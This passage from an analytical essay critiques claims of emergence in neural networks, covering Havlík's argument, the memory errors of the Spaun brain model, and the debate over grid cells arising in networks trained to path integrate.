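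The defence shows that the word can be informative, but Yudkowsky's objection was that it doesn't explain anything, and Anderson's example supports him. Superconductivity was just as emergent during the 30 years when nobody could explain it as it was afterwards, so calling it emergent can't be the explanation. The same goes for Hopfield's network. Someone who knew nothing about energy could correctly say that the network's memory emerges from interactions among neurons, but would not know that three errors produce the mirror image.

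Havlík gives the fullest recent argument on the other side. He rejects the definition of Wei and colleagues as too superficial because it relies on the shape of a graph and ignores what happens inside the network. He argues that the abilities of deep networks are emergent in the same sense as collective phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology. Each artificial neuron performs a simple operation and has none of the network's abilities. The network is nonlinear, so the contributions of its neurons don't simply add up, and it can be very sensitive to small changes. He cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021) in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion had the same effect as choosing all the starting weights again at random. From this complexity he infers that nobody can deduce a network's abilities from the behaviour of its neurons, or work back from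 an ability to the neurons responsible. He compares this with Bedau's "underivability except by simulation" and concludes that the abilities must be emergent.

The premise about single neurons is right, and it is enough for emergence in McKenzie's sense, where the whole has a property that its parts lack. The sensitivity to tiny changes is less relevant than it seems. It means that two training runs can end with very different weights, but both networks can still learn to recognise cats. When they do, that ability did not depend on the tiny change. This gives researchers a reason to look for an explanation at a higher level than individual weights, and the sensitivity doesn't show that no such explanation exists.

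Havlík's argument is weakest where it infers that a network's behaviour cannot be derived because the network is complex. Hopfield's network is nonlinear and collective, and no single neuron stores a memory, but a few lines of algebra show what the network will do. So a network can have all the features that Havlík starts from and still have a short explanation. Large language models may turn out to be different, but that needs to be investigated, and the circuits that Serre and Pavlick review suggest that at least some of the models' abilities can be traced. Havlík is sceptical of such work. When researchers proposed a mechanism for delayed generalisation, in which a network masters new examples long after it has memorised its training set, he replied that a mechanistic explanation "is not a satisfactory goal", because nobody could deduce the generalisation from a detailed description of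 every neuron's activity.

But a mechanistic explanation need not describe every neuron, just as fluid dynamics does not describe every molecule. Havlík also calls every ability of every deep network emergent, so his account can't explain why the model with 175 billion parameters adds correctly and the one with 13 billion usually fails. He does say that the definition of emergence will stay unclear until someone ties it to how information changes inside the network, which is the subject of the mechanistic research he doubts.

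## Spaun: human-like memory errors in a designed brain model

Hopfield's network has only a handful of neurons in its simplest form, and a few lines of algebra explain its behaviour. Spaun has millions of neurons, but people also chose what each of its parts computes. Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo built it to perform several tasks with a single set of simulated brain areas. When Spaun recalls a list of digits, it tends to make mistakes in the same places as people. It should be possible to find out whether its designers built in this similarity.

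### Eight tasks and one arm

Eliasmith and colleagues (2012) introduced Spaun, a brain model with 2.5 million spiking neurons, in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*. Groups of these neurons represent parts of the visual cortex, the prefrontal cortex, the motor cortex and the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Spaun's only input is a sequence of 28-by-28-pixel images of typed or handwritten characters. Its only output is the movement of a simulated arm, which has mass and length, to draw its answers.

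An experimenter selects a task by showing Spaun the letter A and a number from 0 to 7. Spaun can copy a digit in the original handwriting, recognise a digit, gamble on three options whose odds change, recall a list, count, answer questions about a list, and complete a pattern after seeing a few examples. The eighth task is to solve puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test. Nobody alters the network between tasks, and only the gambling task changes any connection weights.

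Spaun recognised 94% of handwritten digits that were new to it, compared with about 98% for people. It reached an adjusted score of 88% on the puzzles. People average 89% on the comparable Raven's matrices, which make up only five of the test's 36.

### From an image of a 2 to a drawing of a 2

Suppose the third digit in a list is a 2. Its image has 784 pixel values. In a talk called *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith (2023) explained that a series of simulated visual areas compresses these values into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, with only 50 entries. Similar images produce similar vectors, so the short vector keeps some of the image's meaning, and the rest of the model can use it in place of the full image. Eliasmith calls such compressed vectors semantic pointers. The firing of a group of neurons represents each one. Further connections then turn the vector for this handwritten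 2 into a standard vector for the concept TWO.

Spaun also has to record that the 2 came third. It has a separate vector for "third", which it combines with TWO through an operation called binding. The result resembles neither vector, but Spaun can use the vector for "third" to recover an approximate copy of TWO from it. Spaun adds each bound pair to the pairs for the earlier digits, so a single vector in the simulated prefrontal cortex holds the whole list.

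Vectors with three entries can show how this works. Let FOUR be (2, −1, −1) and SEVEN be (−1, 2, −1), and let the list be 4, 7. A digit in first position keeps its vector unchanged. For a digit in second position, the entries shift one place to the right, with the last moving to the front, so SEVEN becomes (−1, −1, 2). Adding the two vectors gives the memory (1, −2, 1).

To find out which digit came second, we reverse the move, which gives (−2, 1, 1). This is SEVEN mixed with a displaced copy of FOUR. To identify the digit, we compare this vector with the one for each known digit by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. FOUR scores −6 and SEVEN scores 3, so the answer is SEVEN.

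Spaun's binding operation, circular convolution, is a more general version of this. It rotates one vector past the other and calculates a sum of products at each step, so it can bind any two vectors of the same length. The leftover mixture causes errors because every digit comes out of memory with noise from the other digits, and the comparison is more likely to pick the wrong digit when the right one was stored weakly.

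When the experimenter shows a question mark, the simulated basal ganglia reroute signals from memory towards the motor areas. Spaun recovers the first digit, converts it into a drawing command and expands the command into forces at the arm's joints. It then does the same for the next position, and at the third position the arm draws a 2.

### How closely the errors match

Spaun shows two effects that also appear when people recall a list in order. People usually do best on the first items (the primacy effect), and they do somewhat better on the last items than on those in the middle (the recency effect). Psychologists show these effects with a serial-position curve, which plots how often people recall each item against its position in the list.

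Eliasmith and colleagues compared Spaun with a published experiment in which people recalled lists of four, five, six or seven briefly shown digits. For each list length, the team ran 40 instances of Spaun, each built separately with randomly drawn neuron properties. The human average fell within the model's 95% confidence interval at 17 of the 22 list positions.

This is a good match but not an exact one. If Spaun's true accuracy equalled the human average at every position, about 21 of the 22 human averages should have fallen inside the intervals. Error in the human averages might account for some of the misses, but the comparison included no measure of their spread. The intervals are also fairly wide. At 80% accuracy over 40 runs, an interval extends about 12 percentage points either way. More runs would have narrowed them, but according to Science News' *Simulated brain mimics human quirks*,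 one second of Spaun's activity took two hours to compute.

The choice of experiment counts in the team's favour. In the lecture slides *Large-Scale Model Discussion*, Schwartz (2019) notes that other papers report closer matches, and that the team used the human data that best suited Spaun's task.

In the counting task, Spaun starts from one number and counts up a given number of steps. Like people, it takes longer when it has further to count. Science News mentioned the memory errors, then the counting times, and then quoted Eliasmith: "That's the kind of thing we couldn't program in." He may have meant the counting times alone or both results.

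Part of the counting result follows from the task. Any system that counts one step at a time takes longer to count more steps. If the time per step varies randomly, the total time also varies more as the number of steps increases. Eliasmith and colleagues report that Spaun reproduces the way this variability grows in people.

The duration of each step is more informative. Eliasmith and colleagues say that four constants govern the timing of Spaun's responses in all its tasks. These constants describe how quickly the effects of different neurotransmitters fade, and the team took them from physiological measurements. The team therefore claims that the model's dynamics agree with human behaviour "without fitting". If the constants did come only from physiology, the agreement is a real success, since nobody adjusted them to make Spaun count at a human pace. But the claim is about timing, and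 how accurately Spaun recalls each position also depends on how strongly its memory stores each item.

### Where the two ends of the curve come from

Two years before Spaun appeared, Feng-Xuan Choo, who later helped build it, described a smaller model of memory for lists in *The Ordinal Serial Encoding Model* (2010). This model binds items to positions as Spaun does. The main text of the Spaun paper gives no constants for memory strength, so the earlier model is the best guide to Spaun's errors, although the details may differ.

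Choo's model keeps two copies of the list. The items in one copy fade over time. The other copy imitates rehearsal, the silent repetition people use to remember a list, by strengthening the stored items whenever a new one arrives. In *A Spiking Neuron Model of Serial-Order Recall*, Choo and Eliasmith say that binding alone does not seem able to explain primacy or recency. They added rehearsal to produce primacy and the fading copy to produce recency.

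Written as equations, with Pᵢ for the vector of position i, Iᵢ for the item there and ⊗ for binding, the two copies are:

- fading copy: Bᵢ = γBᵢ₋₁ + Pᵢ ⊗ Iᵢ, where the decay constant γ is less than 1
- rehearsed copy: Rᵢ = ρRᵢ₋₁ + Pᵢ ⊗ Iᵢ, where the rehearsal gain ρ is greater than 1

The full memory is the sum of the two. Each item enters each copy with strength 1, and every later item multiplies it by γ in one copy and by ρ in the other. In a list of n items, item i therefore ends up with strength γⁿ⁻ⁱ + ρⁿ⁻ⁱ. A decay of 0.7 and a gain of 1.2, chosen only for illustration, give these strengths in a list of five:

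| Item | Fading copy | Rehearsed copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 2.07 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 1.73 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.44 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The first item is the strongest, strength falls until the fourth, and the fifth is a little stronger again. This is roughly the shape of the human curve, and a model can produce it without neurons. With these constants, it would be hard to defend the remark that nobody could program the memory errors in.

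The shape depends on the constants, however. The last item always has a strength of 2 and the one before it always has γ + ρ, so there is a recency effect in these sums only if γ + ρ is less than 2.

### The constants Choo used

Choo set the decay using an experiment Judith Reitman published in 1974. People listened for tones so that they couldn't rehearse, and after 15 seconds they recalled 65% of the items they could recall immediately. Choo ran the fading copy alone 250 times for each of several decay values and kept the value that reproduced the 65%. He therefore fitted the decay to human data, but not to the serial-position curves he wanted to explain.

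He explains that he set the gain at 1.6 because that value best matched the human recall data in his thesis. Yet he says in his closing remarks that both constants were "independently derived" and that the model needed no parameter fitting. This is fair for the decay but not for the gain. He did keep both constants fixed across forward, delayed and backward recall, so he could not adjust the model for each task.

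A gain of 1.6 causes a problem for recency. For the sum of the constants to stay below 2, the fading copy would have to lose more than 60% of its strength between items. Even at one item per second, only about a millionth would remain after 15 seconds, which is very hard to reconcile with the 65% recall that Choo had tuned it to reproduce. With a gain of 1.6 and the illustrative decay of 0.7, the five strengths are 6.79, 4.44, 3.05, 2.30 and 2.00, which show strong primacy but no recency.

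### What the neurons added

Early in the project, Choo simulated the equations without neurons, and the recall curves did not resemble human data at all. Neither changing the gain nor rescaling the memory vector to a standard length helped. He writes that he almost discarded the model. The human-like curve appeared only when he implemented the equations in spiking neurons.

Choo attributes the difference to the neurons' limited range. Neurons have a maximum firing rate, so a group of them can represent numbers accurately only up to a certain size. As the rehearsed copy grows, it approaches this limit, and multiplying it again has less effect. New items still arrive at full strength. He uses this to explain the recency effect in lists of 10 to 30 items that the model can recall in any order, and it would also contribute to the effect in shorter lists. If the limit cut the effective gain from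 1.6 to 1.1 by the end of the five-item list, the fourth item would have a strength of 1.8, and the fifth would again be stronger, at 2.

Eliasmith's remark is therefore partly right about the memory errors, at least if Spaun's memory works like Choo's. The designers built in one process that favours early items and another that favours late ones, but they did not plan for the neurons' firing limits to correct the balance between the two. That correction was unexpected enough to count as weakly emergent under Chalmers's definition, but Choo found a straightforward explanation for it by comparing the model with a control model that had no neurons.

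Choo and Eliasmith report a result that doesn't fit this account. A version without spiking neurons, written in the mathematical software Matlab, matched human recall well. They used a gain of 1.3, but Choo's thesis reports failures without neurons at gains as low as 1.2, so the lower gain can't fully explain the match. The Matlab version may have limited the size of the memory in some other way. Anyone with both programs could test this by adding such a limit to the failed version. If the human-like curve appeared, it would depend on the limit rather than the spikes.

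### "It is not a brain model"

The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project, objected to Spaun for a different reason. Blue Brain simulates pieces of cortex in much greater biological detail. Markram told Science News that Spaun is "not a brain model," and that it leaves out important properties of neurons and is therefore unlikely to reveal anything about the brain's mechanics.

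Eliasmith and colleagues had already conceded much of this. Spaun lacks many brain areas, and the areas it does have contain too few neurons and perform only some of their functions. The variability of its spikes doesn't always match that of real neurons. It cannot learn a completely new task or move its eye, and its concepts are largely limited to the digits from 0 to 9.

Eliasmith answered, and repeated in his 2023 talk, that a brain's job is to control a body, so a brain model should become a better controller as it becomes more complicated. He argues that large, detailed simulations tend instead to reproduce the kind of data they were built from, such as voltage changes or waves of activity across the cortex. He uses simple neurons because they need less computation, so the model can include more functions. The neuroscientist Christian Machens also valued Spaun for producing behaviour,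 and told Science News that it was a breakthrough in the sense that it captured what was known about the brain.

Whether the missing detail matters depends on the result. The recall curve in Choo's model seems to need one biological property, a limit on firing, which simple neurons have. It may not need the other properties Markram had in mind. Eliasmith said his group had already put very detailed cell models into small parts of Spaun. If someone did this in the memory areas and the curve stayed the same, Markram's objection would no longer apply to this result, though it would still apply to any result that depends on what the simple neurons leave out.

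Eliasmith's argument also has a gap. As Feather and colleagues argued, good behaviour doesn't show that a model works the way a brain does.

### Spaun 2.0

The second version is more than twice as large as the first. Eliasmith says it has 6.3 million neurons and about 20 billion connections, while Choo's doctoral thesis on it, *Spaun 2.0* (2018), gives about 6.6 million neurons. The new version performs 12 tasks. It can sort colour images into 1,000 categories, adjust its movements when the arm behaves differently, and follow instructions that combine several tasks. For example, it can work out that a pattern means "add two" and then apply the rule to a new list. Every part of it now uses spiking neurons, including a part of the motor system that didn't use them in the original.

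Eliasmith also says that the new version's recall is closer to human recall for lists of any length. The closer match doesn't by itself improve the explanation, because it could come from either a better mechanism or a better-chosen constant. He describes the overall architecture as largely unchanged, so the questions about binding, decay and rehearsal remain much the same.

Models built for narrower purposes also use the group's methods. Tsapoitis, Chouinard and Fernandes (2026), in *Modelling Strength-Based Representations in Memory Using Spiking Neural Networks*, used Nengo, the software that runs Spaun 2.0, to study why people may remember words better after reading them aloud. Their model lets them vary the strength of a memory directly.

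### How much is explained

The mechanism is fairly well understood in Choo's model. The rehearsed copy favours early items, the fading copy favours late ones, and the neurons' limits keep the rehearsed copy from overwhelming the fading one. Choo also ran an ablation on backward recall, where people lose much of their advantage on early items but his model did not. Disabling the rehearsed copy brought the model closer to the human results, as it should if that copy causes primacy. The same mechanism probably applies in Spaun, but this will be less certain until someone removes each copy in turn from the full model.

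The origin question is easier to answer here than for a trained network, because the designers recorded their reasons. Choo bound items to positions because a study suggested that macaques categorise items by their order in a list. He used two copies because psychologists had long proposed two memory stores, and he chose the gain to fit human data. The firing limits resulted from the decision to use neurons.

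Whether people remember lists the way Spaun does is mostly an open question. Choo lists several rival models of memory for lists, including purely mathematical ones and trained recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the network. A good match to the recall curve isn't enough to show which one people use.

Choo's version differs from people in some of the finer details. His model put the first two items of a list in the wrong position much more often than people do, and after a delay it recalled the start of long lists better than they do. He attributes both errors to the crude way the model stores or rehearses early items, which is plausible, since the model never repeats anything. Rehearsal is also a doubtful explanation for primacy in Spaun's own task, because a new digit appears every 300 milliseconds, which leaves a person hardly any time to repeat the earlier ones.

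Recordings from animals could be a better test. Choo and Eliasmith cite a study in which neurons changed which items they responded to most as an animal had to remember more items. They expected their model to do the same, because each new item changes the vector that represents the whole list, but they had not finished the analysis when they published. A close match between the model and the recordings would be stronger evidence than the recall curve, because a purely mathematical model of memory does not predict what single neurons do.

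## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Spaun's designers decided what each group of neurons would compute and tested its memory mostly against human behaviour. Engineers who train a network to navigate don't choose what any of its units will compute, but researchers can compare the units with single cells in an animal's brain. In 2018 two teams reported that some units in such networks had come to resemble grid cells, which are neurons with a regular firing pattern. Since 2022 researchers have argued over whether learning to navigate produced this pattern or whether the networks' builders introduced it through the way they set up the training.

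### Place cells, grid cells and path integration

A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires when an animal is in one spot or a few scattered ones. A grid cell, in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots spread evenly over the floor. Each spot has six nearest neighbours, all at the same distance, so the pattern is a hexagonal lattice. The pattern doesn't depend on the animal's speed or direction.

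Both kinds of cell seem to help with path integration, which means tracking position from one's own movement. An animal that walks three metres east and then four metres north in the dark can head straight back to its starting point, five metres away, if it has kept a running total of its movements.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, list four facts that a theory of grid cells should explain:

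- a grid cell fires at the points of a hexagonal lattice;
- grid cells come in groups called modules, and all the cells in a module have the same lattice, each shifted by a different amount;
- an animal has a handful of modules, each with its own lattice;
- there are also "conjunctive" cells, which fire at lattice points only when the animal is heading in a particular direction.

A corridor with 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11, shows why this arrangement suits path integration. An animal using place cells needs 12 of them, one for each position. With two modules, it needs only seven cells. The three cells in the first module take turns, so each fires at every third position, and the four cells in the second take turns, so each fires at every fourth. At position 7, cell 1 of the first module and cell 3 of the second are active, because 7 leaves remainders of 1 and 3 when divided by 3 and 4.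 No other position activates the same pair. When the animal steps forward, each module moves on to its next cell, and this rule is the same everywhere in the corridor. If the cells' firing spots were scattered at random, the brain would have to learn a separate rule for each combination of active cells.

Theorists had designed models of grid cells by hand before anyone trained a network to produce them. In these models, each neuron on a sheet excites its near neighbours and inhibits those further away, which makes the activity settle into a hexagonal pattern of evenly spaced bumps. Conjunctive cells then push the bumps across the sheet as the animal moves. Experiments later confirmed several of the models' predictions. But the theorists had chosen the connections to produce hexagons, so the models could not explain why a brain would use them.

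### The networks of 2018

Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained a recurrent network to report an animal's coordinates from its velocity. Some units developed grid-like firing patterns, which Cueva and Wei had not specified and described as surprising. Many of these grids were square, and other units fired in parallel bands.

Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a larger network to activate the right simulated place cells. They found roughly hexagonal patterns in a layer just before the output and wrote that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

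Researchers measure these patterns with a grid score. They correlate a unit's firing map with shifted copies of itself to make a second map, then correlate that map with rotated copies of itself. If the firing pattern is a hexagonal lattice, the second map matches itself well when rotated by 60° or 120° and badly at 30°, 90° or 150°. The grid score is the lower of the correlations at 60° and 120° minus the highest of the correlations at the other three angles. Blurred random noise can get a respectable score by chance, so researchers need to use it as a control before claiming to have found grid cells.

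Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed an explanation for these patterns in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019). They developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), where they also found faults in the earlier networks. The units in Banino's network scored no higher than blurred noise. When the experimenters removed a wall and let the simulated animal walk out of its training arena, most of the units kept the values they had at the boundary, whereas real grid cells keep firing in their pattern.

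Sorscher and colleagues got much more regular hexagons from a simpler network. It had 4,096 recurrent units, and they trained it to activate 512 simulated place cells in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. They kept the units' firing non-negative with the ReLU function. They also penalised large connection weights, which helped the network keep track of position outside the arena.

### How the training target favours one wavelength

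Their explanation starts with the network's target output, which specifies how active each simulated place cell should be at every position in the arena. In their networks, each cell's target is a narrow bump of excitation minus a broader one, so the cell should be active near its preferred spot and suppressed in a ring around it. Neuroscientists call this shape centre-surround.

Suppose a single hidden unit, with one connection to each place cell, has to reproduce all these targets as well as it can. Two positions very close together have similar targets, so the unit should fire equally at both. When two positions are somewhat further apart, the centre of one overlaps the surround of the other and their targets are opposed, so the unit should be active at one and quiet at the other. Its best firing pattern therefore rises and falls across the arena like a wave.

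The theory also gives the wavelength. If the place cells cover the arena evenly, the similarity between two positions' targets depends only on the distance between the positions. Each possible wave can then be scored separately, by the strength of its frequency in a place cell's target. A wave of frequency zero is a flat pattern, with the unit firing equally everywhere.

To see how the shape of the target matters, suppose that the centre has width σ and the surround is twice as wide. If the two bumps have equal volume, a wave of frequency k (in radians per unit of distance) gets a score of (e^(−σ²k²/2) − e^(−2σ²k²))². If they have equal height instead, the surround has four times the volume of the centre, since it is twice as wide in both directions, and the second term has to be multiplied by four. The scores, in an arena large enough for the walls not to matter, are:

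| Target | Score of a flat pattern | Highest peak at any other frequency | Best pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre only (a Gaussian bump) | 1 | None | Flat |
| Centre minus surround, equal height | 9 | 0.09 | Flat |
| Centre minus surround, equal volume | 0 | 0.22 | A wave of length 6.5σ |

Only the last target favours a wave. A flat pattern scores badly because the two bumps cancel, and very short waves score badly because the bumps are too smooth to contain them, so the target favours a band of frequencies in between.

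However, a wave's score doesn't depend on its direction, so all waves of the best length are equally good, as are their combinations, which can be square, hexagonal or irregular. If the targets are broad compared with the arena, only a few waves fit between its walls. These run mostly parallel to the walls and combine into a square grid. Sorscher and colleagues explain Cueva and Wei's square patterns this way. With narrower targets, waves in many directions fit, and the units learn irregular mixtures of them.

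### Why three waves make hexagons

Firing rates can't be negative, and this breaks the tie between patterns made of one, two and three waves. A single wave, or a combination of two at right angles, goes as far below zero as above it. Three waves of height 1, at 120° to one another, can reach 3 but never fall below −1.5. When all three patterns are scaled to the same average squared activity, the lowest point is −1.4 for one wave, −2 for two and −1.2 for three. The three-wave pattern therefore loses least when negative firing is ruled out.

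Sorscher and colleagues prove a more general result. They add a small penalty for negative firing to their equations and approximate it by a series of powers of the firing rate. The cubic term is the first that distinguishes between the tied patterns. If each wave is drawn as an arrow whose direction and length represent the wave's direction and frequency, this term favors sets of three waves whose arrows add up to zero. Three arrows of equal length add up to zero only if they point 120° apart. Other functions that treat high and low firing differently would have a similar effect.

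It remains to show that three such waves make a hexagonal lattice. Take a wavelength of 1 and add:

cos(2πx) + cos(2π(−x/2 + √3y/2)) + cos(2π(−x/2 − √3y/2))

The first wave is at a crest wherever x is a whole number, and the second wherever −x/2 + √3y/2 is a whole number. The three expressions that multiply 2π always add to zero, so if two of them are whole numbers, the third must be as well. So wherever two waves crest together, the third does too, and the sum reaches its maximum of 3.

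One of these peaks is at (0, 0). Its six nearest neighbours are at (0, 1.15), (0, −1.15), (1, 0.58), (1, −0.58), (−1, 0.58) and (−1, −0.58). Each is 1.15 wavelengths from it, and they are spaced 60° apart around it. Every other peak has six neighbours in the same arrangement.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on three kinds of network, and all three learned hexagonal grids when the targets had a surround and firing rates or connections could not be negative. When negative values were allowed, the patterns were irregular. One of the three, designed by Yedidyah Dordek and colleagues, receives no velocity and does not navigate. It learns only to represent the activity of place cells but still produces hexagons, which suggests that hexagonal firing patterns don't require path integration.

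### Eleven thousand networks

Several of these papers nevertheless presented grid cells as a result of training networks to path integrate. In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this claim in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* by training more than 11,000 networks with code that earlier teams had published. They varied the type of network, its nonlinear function, the training algorithm and how the target represented position.

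A network counted as successful at navigation if its position error was below 10 centimetres. The standard for grid cells was lenient, since a network passed if even one of its units had a high grid score. Most of the networks learned to navigate, but few met the standard for grid cells.

The exact proportion means little, because it depends on which settings the team chose to vary. They concentrated on settings that had produced grids before, but also included targets for which the theory of Sorscher and colleagues predicts no grids. The results for each type of target are more useful. Networks that had to report coordinates, or a distance and an angle, learned no hexagonal grids, and neither did networks with Gaussian targets, which have no surround. Grids appeared with a particular centre-surround target, which did not improve navigation.

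The team then found that some of the papers, including the one from 2019, described this target as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but the code computed a difference of softmaxes. It rescaled each Gaussian so that its values across all the place cells added up to one, which gives the two Gaussians equal volume.

In the table above, this change in normalisation is the difference between a target that favours a wave and one that favours a flat pattern. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as the papers had described it, no grids formed. The 2023 paper describes the normalisation as only "slightly different", but nothing suggests that anyone hid the change, since the paper reports the softmaxes in its methods and explains that the normalisation was meant to match the one Banino's team used. Still, a reader who rebuilt the model from the earlier papers and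 not from the code would have failed to reproduce its main result.

Schaeffer and colleagues also varied the relative heights of the two Gaussians. No lattices formed where the theory predicts none, but where it predicts lattices, most networks still scored no better than blurred noise. The team searched this region more densely, with 1,086 runs, and compared each run's grid scores with those of networks trained on the difference of softmaxes. One run outscored the comparison networks, but two others that differed from it only in the random seed that set their starting weights did not.

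This figure covers only networks trained on differences of Gaussians, so it is not the share of all networks that form grids. The standard was also high, because the comparison networks used the target that works best. But under any standard, the failure of the other networks trained with the same recipe means that the result was specific to one trained network rather than a general product of the recipe.

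The same study raised three further problems. The spacing of the grids increased with the width the researchers had chosen for the target, as the theory implies. The formula above gives waves about 78 centimetres long and lattice points about 91 centimetres apart for a centre 12 centimetres wide. The spacing is therefore not weakly emergent in Bedau's strict sense, and it can't count as a prediction about the brain. Almost every network also learned a single module, whereas animals have several. When the team gave the simulated place cells several firing spots of varying sizes, as real place cells have, the networks navigated just as accurately but the grids disappeared.

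Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that these models would very probably not have predicted grid cells if nobody had already discovered them. That seems right for hexagons, since Cueva and Wei's network, which had the least specialised target, produced square grids. But the broader idea of a lattice predates the discovery of grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington mention earlier theoretical work that proposed representing space periodically and predicted square lattices.

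### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, which argued that the new results were entirely consistent with their theory. They wrote that hexagonal grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and fail to emerge when it predicts they should not.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) responded in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that this confirmed their point. The theory uses the frequencies in the training target to explain why a certain target produces grids, and the same explanation works for a network that never navigates. They also objected that the reply had described their 2022 paper as a complaint about fine-tuning. They said that all deep learning involves choosing settings, but that here researchers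 had chosen an unlikely target in order to get grids and then credited the grids to path integration.

The rest of the exchange concerned particular experiments. By the rejoinder's account, the reply made two specific claims against the 2022 results.

One claim in the reply was that the grids tolerate changes in the width of the target. The reply had shown this for widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, while the original sweep ran from 8 to 20. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the wider sweep with networks of 4,096 units, the size Sorscher's group had used, and the grids again disappeared at some widths.

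The reply's other claim was that Gaussian targets can produce lattices, and the code released with it produced square ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more elaborate network, similar to Banino's, which randomly switched off half of the units in one layer at each training step. When they reduced this dropout, or changed the learning rate or the training algorithm, the lattices vanished but the network still navigated well. They also tried Gaussian targets from 5 to 50 centimetres wide in the simpler network and found no lattices that stood out from noise.

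The rejoinder also reported a problem for the theory itself. Non-negative firing should favour hexagons over squares, but switching the networks to ReLU raised the scores for square patterns more than those for hexagonal ones. Some units in the ReLU networks had clearly square maps.

Despite the tone of the exchange, both groups agree that a plain Gaussian target should not normally give hexagons and that a centre-surround target can. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that papers with titles and summaries about path integration gave the target too little prominence. As they point out, even the 2023 paper leaves the target out of its highlights, summary and introduction, although a short notice on its first page does call "center-surround outputs" essential. The reply's claim that grids appear "precisely" when the theory predicts is harder to defend. The theory is right about the cases it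 rules out, but most of the networks that met its conditions for a difference of Gaussians formed no grids.

### What path integration does contribute

In their review of this dispute, Dorrell and Whittington don't think sensitivity to settings invalidates the models, because a brain could have the right settings. They are more worried about the centre-surround target, since nobody has observed place cells with that firing pattern.

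They also find that path integration helps align the grids. When researchers ask only for an efficient representation of position, they can get hexagonal lattices, but these fall into two groups, one rotated by 30° relative to the other. Adding path integration to the task gives all the lattices the same orientation, as in a real module.

Giving all the cells in a module the same lattice is ideal for updating position because one rule then works everywhere, as in the corridor. It is a wasteful way to represent position, though, because every cell's firing repeats at the same distance, and the module as a whole cannot distinguish positions one repeat apart. Rotating some of the lattices would help with this.

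Multiple modules require a nonlinear measure of how well a code represents position. Many models use what Dorrell and Whittington call a linear measure, which keeps rewarding a network for separating two positions even after it can easily tell them apart. A nonlinear measure stops rewarding the network once the two are distinct enough, so the network gains more by separating positions that are still easy to confuse. Combinations of cells from several modules are good at this.

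Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best representation under each combination of these conditions, with non-negative activity and limited total activity throughout. When neurons are scarce, the results are:

| | Linear measure | Nonlinear measure |
|---|---|---|
| Without path integration | Place cells | Cells with several scattered firing spots |
| With path integration | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

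When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells are best in all four cases. The calculation therefore gives place cells and grid cells as solutions to versions of one problem, without a centre-surround target. It doesn't yet show both kinds of cell developing side by side in one network, which Sorscher and colleagues had suggested as future work.

From this and other work, Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the field largely agrees on three ingredients: path integration, an accurate code for position that a nonlinear decoder can read, and biological limits such as non-negative and low firing rates. They helped to develop the nonlinear measure, so they are not neutral. But they know of two models in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution, and the second comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading critics of the earlier networks. That model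 used the same nonlinear measure, along with several other training objectives. Dorrell and Whittington still acknowledge in their review that it is unclear exactly which conditions are necessary, especially for ordinary recurrent networks.

### Inside the networks and inside the brain

Sorscher and colleagues explain in detail how their own network works. Without a velocity signal, its activity stays in one of many stable patterns. These patterns form a surface shaped roughly like the skin of a doughnut, where going far enough in one direction leads back to the start, just as a grid repeats. The connections of any one unit look disorderly. But when the team arranged the units on a sheet by the positions of their lattices and averaged their connections, they found that units on average excite near neighbours and inhibit distant ones, as in the hand-built models. A velocity signal excites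 the front edge of each bump of activity and inhibits the back edge, which moves the bumps along.

Ablations seemed to confirm that grid cells perform path integration. Disabling the units with the highest grid scores made the network's position estimates much worse, while disabling the lowest-scoring ones had little effect. However, Dorrell and Whittington cite two later studies of similar networks, by Schøyen and colleagues and by Pettersen and colleagues, in which path integration was done by band cells, units that fire in parallel bands. Those networks could still track position without their grid cells. Chu and colleagues explain this by showing that the networks split movement over a floor into movement along two lines. Each set of band cells tracks one line, and the training target then leads the network to build grid cells from the bands.

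The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Sorscher and colleagues judged position from the place cells that the network activated, so the damage they saw could have been to the output rather than the tracking. But if band cells track position and get low grid scores, disabling the low scorers should have done more harm than it did. To resolve this, someone would need to remove the grid cells and the band cells in turn from the same network, and measure the stored position separately from the output.

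The origin of the grid patterns is better understood. The training target favours a particular wavelength, the requirement that firing rates be non-negative favours patterns made of three waves over those made of two, and path integration aligns the lattices. Nobody has explained why so many networks that met the theory's conditions learned something else, or why changing the random seed was enough to lose the grids. The theory describes the best pattern for a fixed target, but a recurrent network may reach a different solution during training that works just as well.

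Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks trained to navigate could predict the activity of cells in the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice could. This comparison resembles the standard that Feather and colleagues later proposed for brain-like models. But these networks have few proper grid cells and only one module.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the networks did well because their activity varies in many independent ways, which gives a statistical fit more patterns to combine. They found that networks with more varied activity made better predictions, although they called this preliminary evidence. A control by Sorscher and colleagues also supports this idea. They generated random firing maps that matched recorded rat cells only in their averages and in how activity at different positions varied together. These maps, which no network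 had produced, predicted the cells about as well as another animal's recordings did. A high score on this test is therefore very weak evidence that a network tracks position the way a brain does.

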